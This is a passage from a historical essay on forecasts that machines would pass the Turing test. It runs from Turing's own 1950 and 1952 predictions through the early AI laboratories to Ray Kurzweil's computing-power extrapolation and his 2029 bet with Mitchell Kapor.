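# Forecasts that machines will soon pass the Turing test: who made them, how, and with what at stake

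## What the Turing test is, and what Turing himself forecast

The Turing test is a typed conversation in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and in the same paper he forecast how well computers would do at it in about fifty years. Scientists, futurists and company executives have named dates since, some for passing the test and some for machines that match people in nearly everything the mind does. In the 2020s some language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) passed short versions of the test, but stricter versions have either not been passed or not been tried. Many of the forecasters had a financial stake in AI, and critics argue that this makes them poor judges of what it can do. A forecast that fails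 under one set of rules can come true under another, so checking these forecasts requires knowing the rules of the test in some detail.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), the judge, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them questions, reads their typed answers, and at the end must say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong verdict and may lie, for example by saying that his longest strands of hair are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though typing "I am the woman" doesn't help, since the man can type the same.

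Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and he offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?". Later in the paper a man plays B, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. People now call this version the Turing test. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), argues in his introduction to the 1950 paper that the game between a man and a woman still sets the baseline for scoring. On his reading, if interrogators mix up the man and the woman in, say, 40 games out of 100, a machine has to cause about 40 errors too. Turing gave no figure for this baseline.

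The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness, as Turing called each hidden player, declines to write the sonnet. After about thirty seconds, the witness gives the sum as 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

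Turing conceded that the game is hard on machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is too slow, and a machine might do something that should be called thinking yet converse very differently from a person. Copeland infers that Turing never meant the game to define thinking, because failing it shows little about whether a machine thinks, even if passing is arguably enough to show that it does.

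### One witness or two

In Turing's 1950 game, a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and must say whether it is human or machine. Turing described this version too. His 1950 paper mentions the game "with the player B omitted", which he likened to an oral examination, and in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 he had a jury question witnesses one at a time. Some witnesses would be people, to stop the jurors from answering "machine" every time without proper thought. The machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jury. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) traces the idea back to a 1948 version that Turing based on chess.

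A machine's score has to be interpreted differently in the two forms of the test. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine. An interrogator who cannot tell the witnesses apart has to guess, and will pick the machine as the human half the time. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which it is picked as the human, so it can be compared with a baseline of 50%. A two-party test has no such baseline, because a wary interrogator can call every witness a machine. The machine then scores zero even though the interrogator has not distinguished it from a human.

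Copeland reports that in a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. In ten interviews that compared people with Parry, an early program that simulated a paranoid patient, four of the judges' five mistakes were taking a human for the computer. Copeland prefers the three-party form for this reason. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, add that the score of the human witnesses probably depends on the reputation of the machines, because people are easy to recognise while AI systems are poor. A machine's two-party score therefore means little without the scores of real people in front of the same judges.

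### The forecast of 1950

Turing believed that in about fifty years people could programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling correctly which witness was which.

Turing's five-minute, 70% figure is a forecast about the state of computing around 2000. The test's criterion is that the interrogator cannot reliably tell machine from human or, in Turing's own version, errs as often as when telling a man from a woman. An interrogator who gets seven verdicts in ten right can still tell the difference fairly well. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that the figure is not part of the criterion.

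Turing's forecast is easily confused with his criterion for passing the test, partly because of his wording. He introduced the forecast as his belief about "the more accurate form of the question", and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) lists it as one in a series of his questions and conditions. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, went further and made 30% the pass mark, on the grounds that judges in the man-woman version of the game seem in practice to be right about 70% of the time. If that were so, the forecast and the criterion would coincide, but nothing in Turing's paper supports the 70% figure. Copeland also found commentators who had the number backwards, with computers deceiving the interrogator 70% of the time.

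Turing began his fifty-year estimate with the memory a machine would need. He measured storage capacity in binary digits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. Estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. Turing inclined to the low end and thought the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 digits, roughly a six-thousandth of 10^9, but he thought 10^7 was practicable with existing techniques. He was not worried about speed, since parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

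What remained was the programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The product matches the storage estimate, but Turing assumed the fifty years rather than deriving them; six hundred workers would have needed only five. The calculation shows that the job was not absurdly large for half a century, provided that a programme of the right size would do and that somebody knew what to write in it. Turing did not rely on it heavily. He allowed for no wasted work, remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed a machine that would learn as a child does. He also wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and that the only satisfactory support would come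 from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

Computers had the memory Turing specified by the time he expected. His figure of 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, and *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and* (2009) notes that personal computers with about that much became common around the turn of the millennium. But they still could not converse as well as he had forecast. As of 2009, the record belonged to a program that had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators. The blog essay *Turing's intelligent machines* objects that Turing was never forecasting storage, only saying how much the game would take. The essay is right about the grammar of his sentence, but he plainly expected engineers to supply the memory. His estimate was wrong about the programming, which he had called the main problem.

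### "At least 100 years"

Turing gave his other forecast in a discussion that the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952 and first broadcast four days later. The archive of King's College, Cambridge, holds a typescript titled *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). Turing spoke with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Newman said he would like to be present at the match between man and machine, but supposed it would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred?" Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

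No recording of the broadcast survives. The script that Copeland printed carries a note that nobody had checked it against the broadcast version, and the speakers, especially Turing, changed their lines before going on air. But the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the scripts and describes the final version in the BBC's archive, quotes the same words in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, so the remark seems authentic. She considers it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000.

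It is unclear whether the two dates contradict each other. Copeland thinks they concern different achievements. He takes the 1950 forecast to be about a 30% error rate in short conversations, and the 1952 remark to mean that until at least 2052 no computer will cause as many errors as the man does in the game with the woman. This is plausible, but it reads a good deal into Turing's words that he did not say. Newman had asked when a machine would stand "any chance", which sounds like a lower standard than matching the man. The phrase "no questions barred" can't explain the whole difference either, since Turing let the interrogator ask nearly anything in both years.

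He may simply have become more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception of the paper had already had that effect, but in a BBC talk in May 1951 he still saw no limits to what computers could achieve, according to the mathematics site The Aperiodical (2018). A spoken answer of nine words is too short to settle the question. It is fairest to record both dates with their conditions, and not to say that Turing promised a full pass by 2000.

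### What the pass mark decides

Suppose that 100 interrogators each question a machine and a person for five minutes, and that 35 of them pick the machine as the human. This result would fulfil Turing's forecast, which required only 30% to choose wrongly. The same machine would clearly fail a test that required 50%, because interrogators who were only guessing would be right 65 or more times in fewer than one in 500 such trials.

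Jones and Bergen call the 30% mark arbitrary and consider 50% better justified. They also want a very simple chatbot, such as ELIZA from the 1960s, tested in the same set-up as a control. It should score below chance, since otherwise a good score for the machine may only mean that the experiment was too insensitive to tell machines from humans. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) also considers 30% too low and sets 50% for the three-party form. For the two-party form it requires that no judge identify the machine or, in a milder version, that 90% of judges take it for human, a threshold that the human witnesses at Dartmouth might well have missed.

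The length of the conversation matters as much as the percentage. The Long Bet, a $20,000 wager made in 2002 on whether a machine will pass by 2029, gives each judge two hours with each candidate, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. If those two hours are treated as 24 independent five-minute conversations, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, a judge who goes with the majority and tosses a coin to break ties will be right about 98% of the time. A machine that exactly fulfils Turing's forecast could therefore lose nearly every two-hour test. Assuming independence favours the judge, since a machine that copes with one conversation will probably cope with the next. But a long conversation also lets the judge try things a short one does not, such as returning to something the witness claimed an hour earlier.

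Expert interrogators also make the test harder. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French proposed identifying the machine by measuring how quickly a witness recognises a word after seeing a related one, an effect he thought only human experience could produce. Copeland replies that the rules allow questions but not measuring equipment. Turing also wanted a jury without experts on machines. Hours of expert questioning may be a better test of a machine's abilities, but that test is harder than the one Turing described, and a machine's failure in it does not disprove a forecast about his version.

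### Two targets, and who gains from a date

Many forecasts leave out the Turing test and instead give a date for human-level AI, a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Recent forecasters often call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Turing treated the two separately. He forecast that machines would play the imitation game well in fifty years, but he only hoped that they would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" and gave no date for it.

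A machine can pass a short test and still fall far below human level elsewhere. Five minutes of typed talk touch few of the things people do with their minds, and Turing was content to let the machine delay its answers or misspell words to seem more human. But conversation is itself an intellectual task, so anyone who forecasts human-level AI for a given year comes close to forecasting that a machine could pass the test by then, at least if its makers hide its superhuman arithmetic. A history of Turing-test forecasts therefore has to include these broader forecasts, even though most don't mention conversation. A machine that passed the test would not prove the broader forecasts right. Some researchers want a test that would link the two more closely, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* proposes a strict form of the game as a foundation for evaluating AGI.

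Forecasters also differ in what they stand to gain. A financial stake here means pay, shares, funding, sales or prize money that depends on others believing AI will succeed. Turing had a non-financial reason for wanting to be believed. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, recalled the 1950 paper as "propaganda", which Turing wrote to persuade philosophers and scientists to take the intelligence of computers seriously. His financial stake was slight by comparison. He was deputy director of the Computing Machine Laboratory at Manchester, which presumably stood to gain if the public expected much of computers. The BBC paid him 20 guineas and his expenses for the 1952 discussion in which he gave the later of his two dates.

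## 1956–1984: the first AI laboratories and their promises

The next people to put dates on machine intelligence were trying to build it. Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and over the next decade some of the field's founders set up laboratories, largely with government money. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many published forecasts to their original wording for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. He also found that some of the most quoted forecasts sound more extreme out of context. They are about chess or about machines that could do all mental work, and none of the famous ones gives a date for passing the Turing test.

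### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics considered to have considerable aesthetic value. His fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

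Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's reasons at length. He argued that computers had so far mostly solved problems that people could state in numbers and work through by a known procedure, unlike most executive decisions. He and Newell thought they had found a way to approach messier problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a good answer but do not guarantee one. The program they wrote with J. C. Shaw proved mathematical theorems, and they also used it to predict how people would tackle the same problems. Other machines played fair checkers and rudimentary chess, and composed counterpoint. Simon conceded that successful examples were "still very few". In each of his predictions, he assumed that within ten years programs would excel at a task they could already do a little.

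He then told the audience that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this larger prediction.

A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts chess as the only one of the four predictions to have come true. But when the computer scientist William Rapaport e-mailed Simon to ask for a citation, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. This is hard to accept when the prediction that was easiest to check came true so late. He also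 told Rapaport that the reasons for the predictions had "nothing to do with the Turing Test", so they should not be counted as failed forecasts that a machine would pass it.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, where Newell also worked, objected within months. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell replied in the same journal with *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), summarizing his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

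### Twenty years, 1978, a generation

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can keep it even in jobs that machines do better, if those are the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon himself separated what machines could do "technologically" from what people would still do "economically". He expected people to go on working, but he also claimed that machines would be technically able to do any human job by 1980, and that was wrong.

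The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly gave dates, usually with error bars. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He thought people could then set the machine to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

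In 1962 Good, reasoning from animal intelligence, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Its makers could educate the baby Newton and ask it to design its successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, would arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the machines he forecast in 1962 and 1970 are similar enough to compare, his central date moved sixteen years later in the eight years between the forecasts.

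Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, made a vaguer forecast in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and said he believed Simon shared this view. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

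The evidence is weaker for John McCarthy, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The earliest estimate Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy himself was "five to 500 years", given in 1977.

### The interview in *Life*

Minsky may never have made the most dramatic forecast attributed to him. In a *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach added that many other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful, and that a common reply was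 "give us 15 years".

According to the histories that Muehlhauser collected, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he still called it "made up". In 2016, Muehlhauser asked whether anyone had kept a copy of the rebuttal.

Darrach was unreliable on much else. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described hurrying after Shakey for a block down a corridor as it looked into one room after another, but Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the project, said afterwards that the team had been changing computers throughout the visit and had never demonstrated anything. Darrach also told readers that a suitably equipped Shakey could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, although the historian Daniel Crevier writes that it could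 barely get along a straight corridor.

Minsky's own statements do not settle the matter either. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that in 1993 a former associate warned him about Minsky's "outrageous utterances" and advised him to use nothing that Minsky wouldn't say three times. So Minsky may have said something of the kind as a provocation. He later claimed that in those years he had shared McCarthy's very wide range of dates, but this fits badly with what he wrote in 1967, and Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981.

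Still, a disputed quotation in an article with this many errors is poor evidence of what Minsky expected, and his own 1967 text is much better. The "15 years" attributed to his unnamed colleagues deserves the same caution, since it comes from the same reporter. Even so, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites the article as its example of the claim that AI is just around the corner.

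Darrach was sober about machines' ability to converse. He reported that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English, and that no program could handle a large vocabulary, let alone talk easily about a broad range of subjects. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to make clear to the machine that "Mary had a little lamb" does not mean she ate it for lunch.

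### Chess and the successful first step

The early dates followed from beliefs about what intelligence is. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers believed they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. On this view, building a program that played great chess would solve most of the problem of machine intelligence. The evidence against this was easy to see, since many brilliant chess players are unremarkable at other things and many brilliant people play chess badly. Deep Blue eventually won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, which brought computers no closer to conversation.

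Researchers also treated success on a small problem as the first step towards solving a large one. *Fortune* magazine called this the "first-step fallacy" in 1982 and gave the combinatorial explosion as the reason it fails. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. Simon and Newell counted on heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce the search, but somebody had to find good ones for each new subject, since those for chess don't help a program understand a nursery rhyme.

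The hardware looked nearly good enough. Turing had not worried about speed, and at a 1961 panel discussion Minsky said it was possible that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that computer. Ignorance of how people think did not seem a serious obstacle either. According to a 1994 history by Harvey Newquist, most early researchers expected to overcome it within years.

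### What their colleagues expected

At the same discussion, Minsky offered to bet that the 704 could read print faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait: "Will I live so long?" McCarthy had already told Pierce that his picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, was also cautious. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single component has an easily described function. Later language models use neural networks organised in roughly this way, though they run on conventional chips.

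Most early papers on AI gave no dates at all. Researchers who expected slow progress probably had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts may overstate how hopeful the field was. The one survey from the period points the same way. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers that 67 British and American computer scientists had given the year before, when asked how long it would take to build computing systems with adult human intelligence:

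| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The middle respondent expected such systems between 1992 and 2022. All 67 respondents worked in machine intelligence or close to it, yet nearly three quarters chose a date more than 20 years away, which fits poorly with the mood Darrach had described two years earlier. The survey apparently did not ask how confident they were, so firm beliefs and guesses count equally. Muehlhauser knows of no comparable survey before 2005.

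The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial case against the optimists, first in the RAND report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and then in an expanded version, the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that programs for games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all improved quickly and then stalled, for much the same reason. People notice what matters in a situation without checking every detail, and they use context to understand ambiguous sentences. The programs of the time had to work through explicit facts and rules, and Dreyfus saw no sign that adding more of them would give programs these abilities.

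AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus's report, and Muehlhauser found that those who did often misstated its argument. He had expected the report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. McCorduck's history gave him the opposite impression, that Dreyfus was badly informed and researchers were right to ignore him. Dreyfus made himself easy to dismiss by repeatedly calling things impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s. Taken literally, some of those claims look wrong now that language models running on digital computers handle ambiguous sentences well.

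Armstrong and colleagues think that Dreyfus could have changed AI research for the better if he had been less antagonistic. They compare his report with the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. Dreyfus's predictions proved far more accurate, although he was an outsider and the proposal, written by experts about their own field, should by all reasonable measures have been the better guide.

### Grants and exaggeration

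AI research depended on grants, and governments cut them after two official reports found disappointing results. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI in Britain, and the British government relied on it to end support at all but two universities. At about the same time, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, reduced its spending on AI after Congress told it to prioritize research with a military purpose over basic science. But the damage was uneven. Nils Nilsson, another head of the Shakey project, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

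Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that when AI funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He is a credible witness because he was criticizing his own field. But he named no forecast, and he may have had oversold programs in mind more than promised dates. If he meant the 1970s, when funding was scarce, his remark cannot explain the forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky, which came earlier.

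A speaker in a Big Think video tells a popular story that researchers, in their proposals, asked the Defense Department for millions of dollars and promised to deliver the machine in ten years. The speaker names no researcher or proposal, and wrongly says that Turing never made any prediction about his test. The story may be true, but someone would have to check it against the proposals to know.

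The proposal for the robot later called Shakey does contain dates. Its long-range goal, for 1970 to 1980, was a machine that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment, and it outlined only the first steps. The proposal was plainly written for a military reader, and a reconnaissance robot is far from a machine that passes for human.

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop also told the Rockefeller Foundation, in their request for funding, that they expected a significant advance from one summer's work. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a study group on the Air Force's future research problems did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider himself thought that people and computers might work in partnership for 10 years or 500 before machines could do such thinking alone.

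### The warning of 1984

By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules to one narrow task. R1, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, the United States responded with new programmes, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about products like R1 and that there was little talk of human-level AI.

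Older researchers were still uneasy, and at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether the field had raised expectations too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's new computing programme collapses, Japan gives up, every start-up fails, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

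Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted that he had missed his own forecast. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought that even fifty might not be enough. Schank probably believed his original estimate, since he had given it to a sceptical colleague in conversation.

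B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that five years before, people in AI had talked about cloning the human mind. He complained that many still saw a few working systems and assumed that more rules, perhaps 30,000, would be enough. People had reasoned the same way from first steps in the 1950s.

Others on the panel were less worried. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their money, since they would still get something useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA saw few "wild-eyed people" in government and expected its funding to continue. An audience member reminded him of the agency's programme on continuous speech, which ran from 1970 to 1975 and ended in severe cuts after people judged it a failure. Ohlander blamed the cuts on new priorities and said there was no chance of a repeat.

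The warnings came from people with a financial stake in AI. Schank had just founded a company, and he feared that big firms would set up AI groups with badly trained staff, get poor results and complain to the Defense Department. Wanting future funding can therefore make researchers cautious as well as optimistic, at least if they expect to be around when their promises are tested.

Predicted dates for human-level AI had almost disappeared from print by then. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match their estimates of the human brain's computing power.

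## 1990–2012: Kurzweil's extrapolation and his bet with Kapor

Moravec and Waltz had predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and entrepreneur, used much the same reasoning to predict when a machine would pass the Turing test, and he repeated his forecast in popular books for more than thirty years. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, who had made his fortune in personal-computer software, that a machine would pass a strict version of the test by 2029. The bet has written rules, so it should be easier to judge than Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, whose meaning is disputed.

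### A range in 1990, a date by 1999

Kurzweil made his first forecast in a short chapter of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990) called *Passing the Turing Test*. He argued that the pass would come in two stages rather than on a single day. First, there would be a period in which some system arguably passed while experts disputed the method. Later, no reasonable person familiar with the field would doubt that computers could pass. He thought the disputed claims would probably begin in the first decade of the 2000s, and he placed the undisputed pass "sometime between 2020 and 2070". The chronology at the back of the book, which Kurzweil Technologies later put online, gives the same range.

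History of Information gives Kurzweil's 1990 forecast as "around 2020" and reports that he had revised it to 2029 by 2005. This makes the forecast appear to move later, because it keeps only the earliest year of his original range, 2020 to 2070. The middle of that range is 2045, so settling on 2029 made his forecast sixteen years earlier.

In his 1990 chapter, Kurzweil anticipated disputes over claims that a machine had passed the test. He wrote an imaginary news report in which Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time, and Dreyfus dismisses the result as hype. Kurzweil thought the technology of 1990 was already close to passing if the judges were naive enough and the conversations short enough. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he himself rejected such a claim, made for a chatbot in 2014.

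By 1995 he had narrowed the date considerably. In a speech he later published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he pretended to look back from 2030. In his story, the University of Texas announces in 2011 that a machine has passed the Turing test, but AI researchers reject the claim. A better version in 2021 convinces Minsky, though not Dreyfus. Scientists finish scanning the entire human brain in 2029, and by then few people doubt that computers will reach human-level intelligence.

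Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has separate chapters for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2019 chapter, there are many reports of computers passing the Turing test, but knowledgeable observers do not accept the tests as valid. Computers pass routinely in the 2029 chapter. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in an online collection of failed forecasts, nevertheless puts routine passing in 2019 and marks Kurzweil wrong. It uses an ellipsis to join a line about the hardware of 2019 to a line about the Turing test that apparently comes from the 2029 chapter. The publisher's blurb for Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* also traces the 2029 date to the 1999 book.

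*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) predicts that computers will pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". AI Impacts quotes the passage in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil has therefore kept the same date since 1999, whereas I. J. Good's central date moved by sixteen years over an eight-year period.

### From neurons to a crossing year

The calculation starts with the brain. Kurzweil used the same three numbers in 1995 and in his 2002 argument for *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002):

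100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He called this a conservatively high estimate, partly because of Lloyd Watts's models of more than a dozen regions of the human auditory system. Kurzweil concluded from them that a program using the same methods as a brain region needs about a thousandth of the computation that the region's neurons could theoretically perform. If so, 2 × 10^13 might be enough.

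Next he needed the rate at which computing power grows for a fixed price, and his figure for this changed. In the 1990 chronology, computing power per unit of cost doubles every 18 to 24 months. In the 1995 speech, speed and memory double every 18 months. In 2002 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year. He also believed that the rate of growth was increasing.

Kurzweil's 1995 speech contains enough numbers to redo his extrapolation. He expected personal computers to perform about 2,000 million instructions per second at the turn of the century. If one instruction counts as one calculation, they then had to become ten million times faster to match the brain, which takes about 23 doublings. At 18 months each, that takes 35 years, so computers match the brain in 2035. Kurzweil reached the earlier date of 2020 by arguing that computers built from many parallel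 units benefit from chips becoming denser as well as faster. If density and speed each double every 18 months, power doubles every nine months, and computers match the brain in about 2017.

The table shows the crossing year for several doubling times, and how that year changes if the brain needs a thousand times less or a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil estimated. Every row starts from 2 × 10^9 calculations per second in 2000.

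| Doubling time | Brain needs 2 × 10^13 | Brain needs 2 × 10^16 | Brain needs 2 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2010 | 2017 | 2025 |
| 12 months | 2013 | 2023 | 2033 |
| 18 months | 2020 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 24 months | 2027 | 2047 | 2066 |

A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so an error of that size in the brain estimate moves the date by ten years if computing power doubles annually and by fifteen if it doubles every 18 months. The method's best feature is that it tolerates such errors as long as the growth continues, since nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of 1,000. The doubling time is a bigger problem. With Kurzweil's own brain estimate, the doubling times in the table give crossing dates that span thirty years.

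Hardware fell behind Kurzweil's forecast. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that a few thousand dollars would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2019. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple desktop computer that cost more than $10,000 and managed about 11 trillion calculations per second. The shortfall is a factor of about 1,800. The comparison is a little harsh, since the same money would have bought more computing power if spent on graphics chips. But even a shortfall by a factor of a few hundred means that Kurzweil was eight or nine doublings too early.

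This may not matter much for the Turing test, because the first machine to pass does not have to be a personal computer. A company or a government can buy ten thousand of them, which gives it a head start of thirteen doublings, or about twenty years at 18 months each. If computing power were the only obstacle, a rich laboratory should have had a conversing machine long before the public could afford one. So the date had to depend mostly on the software.

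### Software from brain scans

Kurzweil agreed that the software was the harder part. His plan was to scan the brain, work out what each region does, build the same methods into a machine and then educate it. In 2002 he expected that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the connections between neurons. He expected people to understand the brain's principles of operation "well within thirty years". This is why his date for the Turing test is later than his date for the hardware. In the 1995 version the computer is ready in 2020 and the scan in 2029.

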